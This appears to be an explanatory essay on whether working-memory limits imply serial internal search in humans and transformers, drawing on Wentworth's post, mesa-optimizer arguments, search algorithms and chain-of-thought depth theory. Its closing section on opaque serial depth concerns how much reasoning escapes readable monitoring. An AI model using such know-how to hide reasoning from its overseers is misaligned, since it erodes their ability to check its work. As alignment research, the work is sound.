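# What working-memory limits imply about serial internal search in minds and transformers

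## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Working memory is the small set of information that a person holds ready for use in the current step of thought. Long-term memory, by contrast, is the store of words, facts and concepts that can last for decades, and *Working Memory Constrains Long-Term Memory in Children and Adults* describes it as effectively unlimited. Working memory holds only about four chunks, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, though psychologists once put the figure at seven. A chunk is several elements that a person stores as one familiar unit. The digits 911 007 101 123, an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, are twelve elements but only four chunks to someone who recognizes the groups.

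Despite their limited working memory, people plan trips, find proofs and move offices, often succeeding on the first try. One explanation is that they have a single, general-purpose internal search process that can work out a plan for almost any goal. Some AI researchers expect capable AI systems to acquire such a process in training, and they cite people as the existing example.

The limit on working memory makes that example hard to interpret. A mind with four places in working memory cannot hold many candidate plans at once, which suggests that any search it runs must take them one at a time. But searching also requires keeping track of what has been explored and what was found there, which can take far more than four places, depending on the algorithm. The same limit can therefore serve as evidence that people search serially or that they get by without much search, and the choice between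 these readings depends a lot on what "search" means.

### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in a post on the forum LessWrong, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). The post begins with the jobs of a man called Benito, who had built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates. He had done most of these jobs only once, and done them decently. Wentworth concluded that people have some general ability to solve problems, and he focused on one part of it, the search for a promising plan. He defined a general-purpose search as one that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not handle every possible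 problem, which would be intractable, and it does not include gathering information or carrying out the plan.

Wentworth wrote the post because people he talked to took "search" to mean what he calls babble and prune, which is producing whole candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones, and repeating. He thinks people rarely plan that way, and gives the example of a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around, so the planner can choose one later. The calendar is tight, so the planner looks there first for a free slot, which then determines which store is close by. The planner also realizes that frozen food has to go home at once, so the slot should be at the end of the day. The planner never compares complete trips. Each constraint rules out many plans at once and leaves a smaller problem. Wentworth does not discuss working memory, but the planner only has to remember a constraint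 or two and the outline of a plan, which would plausibly fit within a limit of four items.

Some standard algorithms work in a similar way. A*, a method for finding short routes, extends partial routes from Los Angeles towards Seattle, through Sacramento or San Francisco, instead of listing whole routes and comparing them. It chooses which one to extend next with a heuristic, a rule that guides a search or replaces it. Here the rule might be to prefer places with less straight-line distance still to go. Wentworth is interested in a general recipe for such rules, which computer scientists call problem relaxation. Ignoring the walls of a maze makes the shortest path a straight line, whose length is a useful guide to the real maze. The same recipe gives "find a free slot first" for the grocery trip. This way, a search can be efficient without being narrow. The rules also tend to depend on the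 surroundings more than on the goal. For example, somebody short of time should check the calendar first when planning a workout, a meeting or a vacation.

This kind of search is retargetable, meaning that it pursues a different goal when only the goal input changes. It can therefore work on its own subproblems. For example, if a longer route includes a leg from Los Angeles to Sacramento, finding that leg is also a route problem, so the procedure can call itself to solve it.

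Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that "general-purpose planning" would be a better name, because "search" brings to mind algorithms such as breadth-first search and A*, though he admitted that "planning" has unwanted associations too. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms, since they don't look like babble and prune either. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the definition is also loose, since it covers anything that turns goals into plans, however it does so. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to cover inverting a matrix to fit a line to data. He would call that a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for processes that generate proposals and evaluate them. Leon Lang asked whether finding a store that meets the constraints doesn't itself involve running through the stores. Wentworth answered that running through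 options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in making it small.

Turner's word suits Wentworth's definition as it stands. A claim about mechanism needs a narrower definition, close to Sourbut's, in which search means finding a plan by generating possible steps or subgoals and evaluating where they lead. Under this definition, the grocery planner is still searching, but someone who drives to the usual store out of habit is not.

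### How a transformer produces an answer

The artificial systems in question are mostly large language models, and nearly all of these are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on the vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens (in a language model, earlier ones), and the second part processes each token's vector by itself. Both parts read from the vector and add their results to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. It produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before running again.

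*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes two consequences for search. Within a pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the pass can carry out. A layer also cannot feed its output back into itself, so if a search has to evaluate five positions one after another, the network must learn the evaluation five times, in five different places. A recurrent network avoids this duplication because it applies the same weights repeatedly. So does a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times within one pass.

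An ordinary transformer can loop by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 × 17 + 9. If the model replies "400" straight away, the product 391 (assuming the model computes it at all) exists only as a pattern in the residual stream, and the remaining layers have to do the addition. If the model first writes "23 × 17 = 391", attention can fetch the product from the text on the next pass, and only the addition is left to do. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, describes chain of thought as a different form of looping that provably lets a transformer carry out any computation a computer can, given enough room.

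A model's context window is all the text it can consult, including what it has just written. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes the window as a "working memory" for the model, a convenient comparison that can mislead. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models given ordinary instructions had near-perfect memory on all ten of the human memory tasks in its comparison, and that telling them to imitate people generally made little difference. If the window were the counterpart of human working memory, transformers would have almost no working-memory limit to discuss.

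The context window stores information, whereas human working memory also selects and transforms it under a tight limit. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes the standard window as mainly a passive, read-only buffer, but that description is too narrow for a model that writes a chain of thought, because the model adds to the window as it goes. The human limit of four chunks is more comparable to the amount of information that one forward pass can fetch from the window and combine, which cannot be inferred from the window's length.

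### Why training might favor search

Nobody writes a search procedure into a language model's weights, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gives the main argument for expecting to find one there. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Behavior alone does not settle whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well without doing any search.

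Their compactness argument is that training tends to favor simple networks, and search is a short way to specify the complicated behavior that some tasks need. The network has to contain only a procedure for finding good actions, not the actions themselves. Suppose a network must output a path through one long, intricate maze. The list of turns is long, but a procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. If training selected strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce the general solver even if it used only that maze.

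Variety pushes the same way. Suppose training has P bits of optimization to spend, and the environment comes in N versions that each need completely different behavior. The network can do x bits of searching of its own on each version, and building a network that can do this costs training f(x) bits. Training must spread what is left over all N versions, so the optimization that reaches any one of them is

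(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each bit of internal search uses up ten bits of optimization in training, for example, internal search is worthwhile only when N is above ten. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which seems fair, but the direction of the effect is believable. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis made the related argument that an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations cannot rely on memorized answers, which creates a direct pressure toward generality where failure is fatal. Wentworth added an argument from recursion, that if solving subproblems is useful, one retargetable search for all of them is more compact than many fixed ones.

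Ivan Vendrov, who had argued earlier that training does not select for inner search, replied that the compactness argument is wrong for current machine learning. Training commonly includes weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. This favors networks with a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and a network with small weights need not correspond to a short program. Vendrov thought recursion was a strong consideration only for recurrent networks, and transformers are not recurrent. But he also wrote that the post had moved him substantially toward expecting inner algorithms like A*, because general methods for producing heuristics exist. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Hubinger and colleagues had themselves expected a penalty on running time to discourage search and the ability to save intermediate results to encourage it.

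In the same comments, Lucius Bushnaq suspected that low norm and short description might be roughly equivalent after all, and Vendrov agreed that this could change his mind. Musat has since proved a version of the equivalence. For looped transformers with fixed-precision weights, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function f (raised to a power and measured in units of that precision) grows like K(f) / log₂ K(f), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem describes the smallest-norm network that computes f, but does not show which network training will find.

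The result differs for networks without loops. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies plain residual networks, which pass a running vector up through their layers as transformers do but have no attention. In these networks, a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights tracks the number of operations in the smallest circuit for the task, although only to within a square. Circuit size counts every operation performed, so a program that runs for a long time translates into a large circuit even if its code is short. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs roughly when running time far exceeds description length. This is true of many searches, which run for millions of steps on a few lines of code.

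Vendrov's objection is therefore fairly strong for ordinary transformers, if Jacot's result applies to them, but it looks much weaker for looped ones. Training on chain of thought could also produce a search that runs almost entirely through the written text rather than within a forward pass, a case that neither theorem covers.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The claim that capable agents run a general-purpose serial search internally has four parts: they search, the search is serial, it is general-purpose, and it is internal. Any of these can be false while the others hold. A chess engine searches, but only for chess moves. Someone who plans an office move on a whiteboard may be running a general-purpose search that is partly outside their head.

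If a system searches, its choice depends on the consequences it imagines, so changing the value it assigns to some future state should change the choice to match. Evidence that equally good choices came straight from features of the present situation would count against search. Good play alone is weak evidence for search because, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, a game like tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play. Written reasoning about the future is also weak evidence. In one example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model wrote a conditional plan for a tic-tac-toe position and picked an optimal move, but misdescribed the board. In another, it claimed two O's and a single empty square where there were one O and six empty squares, and again it moved optimally. Look-ahead from the board it described could hardly have picked that second move. For this reason,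 *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) separates the question of whether the written reasoning has the structure of a search from the question of whether that search drives the decision.

A serial search considers one candidate at a time, and each step depends on the result of the last. In the human example from Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, a chess player envisioning future moves can explore only one possible sequence at a time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), the paper behind that article, puts the throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. If a search is serial, exploring more candidates should take more time, and disturbing an intermediate result should disrupt the steps that build on it. Finding several candidates active at the same stage would be evidence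 against serial search. Transformers could search serially or in parallel, because their layers run in sequence but a single residual stream might carry several candidates at once.

Generality can be tested by retargeting the system, which means changing only its goal, preferably to one it has never pursued, and seeing whether the same machinery returns a sensible plan. If every new kind of goal needs its own training or uses a separate mechanism, the claim fails however well the system plans. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Wentworth's post, proposed a sharper test, checking whether an agent can produce new heuristics for a new task or only reuses the few it already has.

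An internal search happens in neurons or in a network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), not in written text or in a program wrapped around the network. If a model's planning collapsed when it was not allowed to write, that would count against internal search. In one such result, *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found that models up to GPT-4o, even after further training on the task, discovered plans only four or five steps deep within a single forward pass.

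Positive evidence is harder to get. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the activations, but the activations may contain information that the network never uses. NicholasKees and janus discuss probes that seem to find "king safety" in the chess program AlphaZero but may be detecting the number of pieces on the board. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, a causal intervention in which researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the network might store its candidates in a format that the probe cannot read.

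"Internal" also covers different amounts of processing in people and transformers. A person can think silently for a minute, with each result feeding the next. An ordinary transformer makes one forward pass through its layers before it must emit a token. The closest match to a minute of silent thought may be a model's chain of thought. If so, proof that people search internally would be weak evidence about what happens within a forward pass.

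## How much memory a search needs

A searcher is looking for a prize in a maze without loops, where every junction offers three ways on: left, straight and right. The prize is at most six choices from the entrance, and the searcher will recognize it on reaching it. The maze forms a tree with the entrance at its root. One choice leads to any of 3 places, two choices to any of 9, and so on through 27, 81 and 243 to 729. With the entrance, that makes 1,093 places, or nodes. A person could explore the maze on foot, on paper or in imagination, and the order of exploration determines how much they have to remember along the way.

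### Three ways through the maze

Breadth-first search visits every node one turn from the entrance, then every node two turns away, and so on. It finds the nearest prize first, but it has to keep a whole level of the tree in memory to generate the next one. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, put the minimum memory at b^(d−1) nodes for a tree with b options per step and d steps. For the maze, that is 3^5, or 243 nodes. A program that also keeps the last level holds 729. Korf considered memory use the method's worst flaw, since a typical computer of the time would run out within about a minute.

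Depth-first search follows one route to its end, then backs up to the last junction with an untried turn and goes on from there. It has to remember only the current route, which is 7 nodes including the entrance. A common way of programming it instead keeps a list of 13 places still to visit, two from each of the six junctions along the route plus the current one. In either version, the searcher must decide beforehand how deep to go. If the limit is too shallow, the search misses the prize, and if it is too deep, the search can spend a long time in the wrong part of the maze.

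Iterative deepening, the subject of Korf's paper, avoids both problems. The searcher does a depth-first search to depth one, forgets everything, does another to depth two, and continues until the prize turns up. This sounds wasteful, but most of the nodes in a branching tree are at the bottom, and the search visits those only once. In the maze, six rounds make 4 + 13 + 40 + 121 + 364 + 1,093 = 1,635 visits, about 1.5 times as many as one full search. Korf's general count, which leaves out the entrance, is

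b^d + 2b^(d−1) + 3b^(d−2) + … + db,

because the search generates the bottom level once, the level above it twice, and so on. The sum always stays below b^d × (1 − 1/b)^(−2), so the overhead never exceeds a fixed factor, however deep the tree. Compared with a single full search, that factor is 1.5 for three options per step and only about 1.1 for ten.

| Method | Nodes held at once | Nodes visited at most |
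|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 243 to 729 | 1,093 |
| Depth-first | 7 to 13 | 1,093 |
| Iterative deepening | 7 to 13 | 1,635 |

Korf tried 100 random starting positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. A*, which keeps a list of partial routes, solved none of them because it ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 nodes. A version with iterative deepening solved all 100, with solutions averaging 53 moves. It used the same heuristic as A*, but dropped a route once its length plus the estimated distance remaining passed a limit, and raised the limit each round.

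A tight memory limit therefore rules out breadth-first search and ordinary A*, but it allows a serial search that repeats itself. Chess players who think aloud seem to repeat themselves, going back over the same line and taking it further each time, a habit known as progressive deepening. But the repetition was practical for Korf's program because it generated over 1.5 million nodes a minute, which no person can do.

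### Fitting the search into four places

Even a depth-first search requires remembering more than the roughly four items that human working memory can hold. Near the bottom of the maze, the searcher has to remember the six turns of the current route, what the prize looks like and, if there are several prizes, the best one found so far, which makes eight items.

Chunking is one way to fit the route, the goal and the best result into working memory. Someone who knows "left, left, straight" as a single stretch of corridor can hold a six-turn route as two stretches, which leaves one place for the goal and one for the best result. However, this works only where the stretches are already familiar. A more general method is to number the 729 full routes from 0 to 728 and count through them, so that three digits mark the searcher's place. So little memory can be enough in principle because, as Korf's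 analysis shows, the minimum memory for a search grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Eleven bits are enough to tell 1,093 nodes apart. But the searcher still has to convert each number back into a route and imagine where it leads, which also takes up working memory.

The maze can also store information that the searcher would otherwise have to remember. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze without loops will visit every corridor and return to the entrance without remembering any turns. This is a depth-first search in which the walker's position stores the current route. Similarly, a chess player looking at the board only has to remember how the imagined position differs from the real one.

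Notes are the most powerful of these aids. Suppose the searcher writes L, S or R for each turn. At each new junction, they add an L. At a dead end, they look at the last letter and change L to S or S to R. If the letter is R, they erase it and do the same with the letter before. This rule searches the whole maze, and the searcher only has to think about one letter at a time. It would also work for a maze sixty turns deep, but the search would take longer than a lifetime.

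Alan Turing generalized this point in 1936 with an imaginary machine modeled on a person calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a fixed, finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape, which it reads one square at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine can carry out any procedure that a computer can, although its active memory never grows. A language model's chain of thought can serve as the same kind of tape.

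The argument applies only to a system that has a store it can both read and write, and enough time to use it. Even then, it shows only that the system could run a search, not that it does. A person with a notebook can use it to carry out a search or to look up the answer.

Long-term memory is a poor place to keep notes during a search because writing to it is slow. In their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell estimated that storing one symbol there takes 5 or 10 seconds. At that rate, storing all 1,093 nodes of the maze would take about 1.5 to 3 hours. Writing on paper is much faster, and Murdock (1997), summarizing the theory, lists notes as "external memory" alongside short-term and long-term memory.

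### Does a small memory make search serial?

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had spent about fifteen years writing programs that solved problems in logic and other fields, and comparing them with people working on the same problems. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, found proofs by searching trees of about 50 branches, where a blind search would have faced a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. They concluded that people solve problems mainly by using heuristics to make their search selective.

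Simon and Newell described the human system as essentially serial, working in steps of tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Its short-term memory holds a few symbols, and its long-term memory is practically infinite, quick to read but slow to write. They argued that these properties strongly constrain how a person can search, and that a parallel system might search quite differently. They estimated that moving a symbol into or out of short-term memory takes 200 milliseconds. At one such move per node, visiting the whole maze once would take more than three and a half minutes, and real problems are much bigger.

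In this account, neither serial processing nor a small memory implies the other. A mind with four places in memory could in principle hold four half-finished routes and extend all of them at once. Simon and Newell's evidence for seriality was behavioral. They knew of no laboratory result that looked like a simultaneous search of separate parts of a problem, and people always seemed to add to what they knew in small steps. This is decent evidence about the steps that reach awareness or speech, but speech would come out one word at a time even if the process behind it were parallel.

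A newer theory connects the two properties. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the ability to generalize results in a small capacity. (George is the psychologist George Miller, who made the number seven famous in 1956.) Suppose a display shows a red square on the left and a green one on the right. A mind could have a separate code for every combination of color and place, but with 256 colors and 256 places it would need 65,536 codes, nearly all for things it had never seen. With one code for each color and one for each place, it needs only 512 and can represent any new combination immediately. But the codes for red, green, left and right are then all active together, and nothing in them shows which color goes where. Similar colors also get similar codes, which lets a response learned for red carry over to orange but makes the two easier to confuse.

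Frankland and colleagues simulated a world of this size, in which each item's two features stayed joined. One test asked which of two items was more like a third, and the other asked for a particular item from a set. Making neighboring codes overlap improved performance on the first test up to a point, but worsened it on the second, especially for larger sets. For a set of 256 items, the information transmitted fell from 8 bits to about 3, enough to tell roughly eight items apart. The trade-off appears only if retrieval is noisy, but very little noise is enough. An earlier version of the paper, by Frankland, Webb and Cohen, used a neural network with codes modeled on brain cells and reproduced the drop in people's accuracy between three and four colored shapes.

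According to the theory, the mind can avoid the interference in two ways. Practice can give a frequent combination its own code, which is how these researchers understand chunks, and items with their own codes can be processed in parallel. Otherwise, the mind can process items one at a time. The researchers even describe imposing serial processing as the purpose of mental control, not a defect in it.

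If this theory is right, the reusable codes that let a planner represent a goal it has never encountered also interfere with each other when several candidate plans are active together. A general-purpose searcher would then tend to be serial, and practice would make it more parallel but also more specialized. The theory predicts that adding neurons or parameters would not remove the limit as long as the system still had to generalize.

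The step from memory to search is still a guess, though. The simulations cover remembering colored shapes, identifying tones and estimating numbers of dots, but none involves planning. A system that can hold only one candidate at a time might also act on it without considering a second, which would be serial but would hardly count as search. One rival explanation of the limit is that precise neural signals use so much energy that a brain can sustain only a few at once. Frankland and colleagues think this may be true alongside their own account, but if it were the only explanation, a small capacity would not be linked to generality.

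Behavior that looks serial can also have other causes. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a short list of digits and then said whether a test digit had been on it. Each extra digit added about the same amount of time, as if people were checking the list item by item. Frankland, Webb and Cohen got the same linear increase from a network that never goes through a list. It stores all the digits in one set of connections and adjusts its units until they settle on an answer. The increase was most linear when the code for the digits' context had about ten times as many dimensions as the code for the digits themselves. They consider that proportion realistic, but the match depends on it. Simon and Newell had dismissed some evidence for parallel processing because a serial system can be designed to behave the same way, but the network shows that a parallel system can also behave like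 a serial one.

### Does a small memory make search rare?

If keeping candidates in mind is demanding, a mind might do better to avoid generating them. A chess master who sees a good move at once doesn't need to hold any alternatives in memory. On this view, we would expect a system that relies mostly on stored responses, recognition and other processes that never list the options to have a small working memory.

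The simplest stored response is a habit. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe habits as saved averages of the rewards that each action has brought. Using a habit takes no look-ahead, but habits need many trials to form and are unreliable when the surroundings change. Deliberately memorizing a route is quicker than forming a habit. If the prize in the maze is always at the same end point, the searcher needs to store only six turns. If it may be at any of the 729 end points, and a sign at the entrance gives that end point's number, the searcher needs to store six turns for each, or 4,374 in total. At 5 to 10 seconds per turn, memorizing them would take 6 to 12 hours. Long-term memory can hold that many turns, but the searcher would have to start again if the corridors were rearranged, whereas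 a search procedure would still work unchanged.

Parallel constraint satisfaction is more flexible. Each unit in such a network stands for a piece of a possible answer. Connections between units strengthen pieces that go together and weaken pieces that clash, and the units adjust until the network is stable. For a grocery trip, one unit might stand for a slot at the end of the day and another for buying frozen food, with a connection that strengthens both. The network could reach a workable plan without holding two complete plans side by side, so a limit on the number of candidates would hardly matter. Under Wentworth's broad definition, this could count as general-purpose search if the network could be given enough different goals. It would not count under the narrower definition, which requires generating steps and evaluating where they lead.

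However, the connections have to contain the right constraints before the network starts. Constraints that a person meets often can already be in place, but new ones must be assembled on the spot from general codes. Frankland and colleagues expect interference in that case, and expect people to fall back on working serially. The argument from memory use therefore looks strongest for familiar problems and weakest for the jobs Wentworth started from, which a person does only once and still does decently.

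Searching the maze takes a lot of work because of the number of visits, rather than the memory required. Depth-first search makes 1,093 visits, compared with a single act of recall, but needs at most 13 nodes in memory, and notes or a view of the maze can reduce that to almost nothing. People would have good reason to rely on stored answers when a problem keeps coming back or time is short, even if working memory held forty items.

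### Searching with a small budget

Most real planners probably look ahead a little and rely on stored knowledge for the rest. Two mathematical models address how such a planner should use a limited amount of lookahead.

The first concerns the choice between depth and breadth. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, model a planner who can examine only C nodes of an infinite tree before choosing a path. Each examined node is either good, worth 1 point, with probability p, or bad, with a negative value that makes the average zero. Unexamined nodes count as zero. The planner's score is the total along the best path. When good and bad nodes are equally common, the best policy of the simplest kind is to examine two branches at every junction and go as deep as C allows, whatever the size of C. Examining only one branch scores zero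 on average, because it leaves no choice of path. A broader search is better mainly when good nodes are rare and C is small, or when the planner heavily discounts future rewards. Where rarity is the reason, the advantage is small.

A planner that can make twelve visits in the maze could cover every node up to two turns from the entrance, or follow two complete routes of six turns. If good and bad nodes are equally common, full coverage of the first two levels scores about 1.64 points on average in the model, and the two complete routes score about 1.35. Exploring two branches per junction, which reaches most of the way through the third level, does best with about 1.92. Two long routes become a good choice only when the planner can make more visits. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote find that the planner should then usually branch once at the start and follow each route without branching again.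 They say people do something close to this, imagining a few long sequences of events and considering only about five to ten courses of action before deciding.

The result supports deep search, but not serial search. In the model, "capacity" means the number of nodes a planner can examine, not the number of places in working memory. The planner also chooses all the nodes before examining any of them, so no step depends on the result of an earlier one. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote expect, but have not shown, that a planner who could react to each result would still search deeply, though somewhat more broadly. They also assume that rewards in different parts of the tree are unrelated, and they acknowledge that adding up rewards along a path inherently favors long paths.

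In the second model, each step does depend on the last. Sezener and colleagues call their scheme plan-until-habit. The planner looks ahead along a route for a few steps, adds up the rewards it expects there, and uses a habitual value as an estimate of everything beyond:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(M−1)r_M + γ^M Q.

Here r₁ to r_M are the rewards of the M steps examined so far, Q is the uncertain habitual value at the edge, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each further step multiplies the uncertain part by γ again, so the total becomes more certain.

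Before each step, the planner estimates the average gain from looking one step further along each route, given that the result might change its choice of what to do. It extends the route with the largest expected gain, but only if that gain exceeds the value of the time spent thinking. Suppose three routes look worth 10, 9 and 0 points, each with a standard deviation of 10. With γ at 0.95, the value used in the simulations, one more step along either of the first two is worth about 0.8 points, because the result could easily reverse their order. A step along the third is worth less than a thousandth of a point. If the planner loses a tenth of a point for each step of thought, it looks further into one of the leading routes and ignores the third.

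This gives a reason to search less without giving up search. As habits become more accurate, planners gain less from looking ahead, so planning gradually becomes shallower with practice. Time pressure has a similar effect in the model because it leaves room for fewer steps, and people under time pressure do seem to fall back on habit sooner. The model assumes that the planner knows exactly where each action leads and that habitual values are equally uncertain everywhere, so only discounting makes deeper planning more certain. Oddly, this means that a planner who cared about the future as much as the present (γ = 1) would gain nothing from looking ahead.

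The scheme also needs a lot of memory. To pick the most useful route to extend, the planner has to compare all the unfinished ones, which Sezener and colleagues assume are already in working memory. In the maze, the planner starts with three unfinished routes, and each step replaces one of them with three longer ones. There are 13 to compare after 5 steps and 53 after 25, the most steps allowed in any of their simulations. Sezener and colleagues suggest that planning could stop when working memory is full. If it had room for only four routes, that would happen after the first step, unless the planner chunked routes, made notes or had a rule for forgetting the poor ones, none of which the model includes.

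## How network depth limits unwritten reasoning

Unlike a planner with room for only four routes, a transformer can look back at everything in its context, but each forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to use what it finds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) says that a longer context makes the calculation wider but never deeper. The model can feed a result from its last layer back into its first only by writing a token.

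Suppose a person has five cups in a row and a list of 1,000 rearrangements, such as "swap the first and fourth cups". The person can apply them one at a time while remembering only the current order, but this takes 1,000 steps. A transformer can read the whole list at once but has far fewer than 1,000 layers, so if it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps, it cannot get through the list by applying one rearrangement per layer.

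### Problems that outgrow a fixed depth

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, which is also the number of steps it takes when gates work in parallel whenever they can. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, for example as its square or cube. Gates can have any number of inputs, and they can be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs yes when most of its inputs are yes.

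Such circuits can, for example, multiply large numbers and add up long columns of them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. These results assume that the network has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision.

The cup problem probably lies outside TC0. In 1986, Barrington proved that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for lists of every length, provided that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which is a standard conjecture.

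They also prove, without relying on a conjecture, that if the network rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, as real models do, a forward pass can solve only problems in AC0. This class has no MAJORITY gates and is provably smaller than TC0. Its circuits cannot even determine whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones.

Both limits concern lists that grow without end. For a list of any given length, some number of layers is enough, and it can be surprisingly small. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use a method that combines neighboring items in parallel. For the cups, it would merge the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Eight rearrangements become four, then two, then one, in three rounds instead of seven. They prove that a transformer with

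4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can handle a list of n items, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this method, 64 rearrangements need 29 layers, 1,000 need 45, and an 80-layer model could handle about 262,000. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, which does not mean that training would find them.

### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought can note the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so each pass only has to apply one rearrangement to the last order it wrote. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit of T gates can if it writes T steps. At each step, attention fetches the next gate's inputs from the text, the second part of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. The next pass reads that output at its first layer, so all of its layers are still available.

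The number of written steps a transformer needs depends on the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compared this number with n, the length of the input, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In the table, NL is the class of problems a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed right, and P is the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

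| Written steps, up to a constant factor | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute | More than with no steps only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 | – |
| log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC0 | – |
| n | About 1,000 | Any task of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the cups | TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| n² | About 1 million | Whether one place leads to another in a network of one-way links | TC0 does not contain all of NL |
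| Any polynomial in n | No single figure | Exactly the problems in P | TC0 is smaller than P |

The second row gives a tighter limit than Merrill and Sabharwal's original one, and Li and colleagues give a simple argument for it. If a model writes ten yes-or-no tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a wide circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. For 1,000 such tokens, the number of possible chains has 302 digits, which is too many to check this way.

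Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine in t written steps, so a chain of thought can serve as the machine's tape. Their proof assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling values between layers.

Results from small experiments are consistent with the theory. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five elements. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing one of five numbers, while models that wrote out the partial results solved the task. Written steps also give a model more information to learn from, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without reading them back. Those models did not solve the task well, which suggests that the benefit came from reusing the results.

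He and colleagues ask what a trained transformer can still do without the content of its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. They prove that accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling if the chain is replaced by anything unrelated to its content, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. Since the model computes the answer from the finished chain in a single pass, any serial work needed to exceed the ceiling must have happened in the chain. These theorems hold for every transformer, however it was trained.

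The accuracy ceiling for a particular task can still depend on a conjecture. For combining the 60 permutations of five cups that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing, but only if the complexity class TC0 is smaller than NC1. He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out the running result for lists of 8 to 128 such permutations. The models solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to the guessing rate when the researchers erased the written results.

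On two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a depth limit, because nobody knows the ceiling for these problems and a model trained to write before answering may just be bad at answering without writing first. The ceiling for planning an office move is also unknown, so we can't use these theorems to work out how much of that planning would have to be written down.

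### Counting the steps between readable points

TC0 is a coarse measure, because it puts a 12-layer transformer in the same class as a 1,200-layer one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a numerical measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. In an ordinary language model, tokens count as readable but activations do not, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, however much the model writes.

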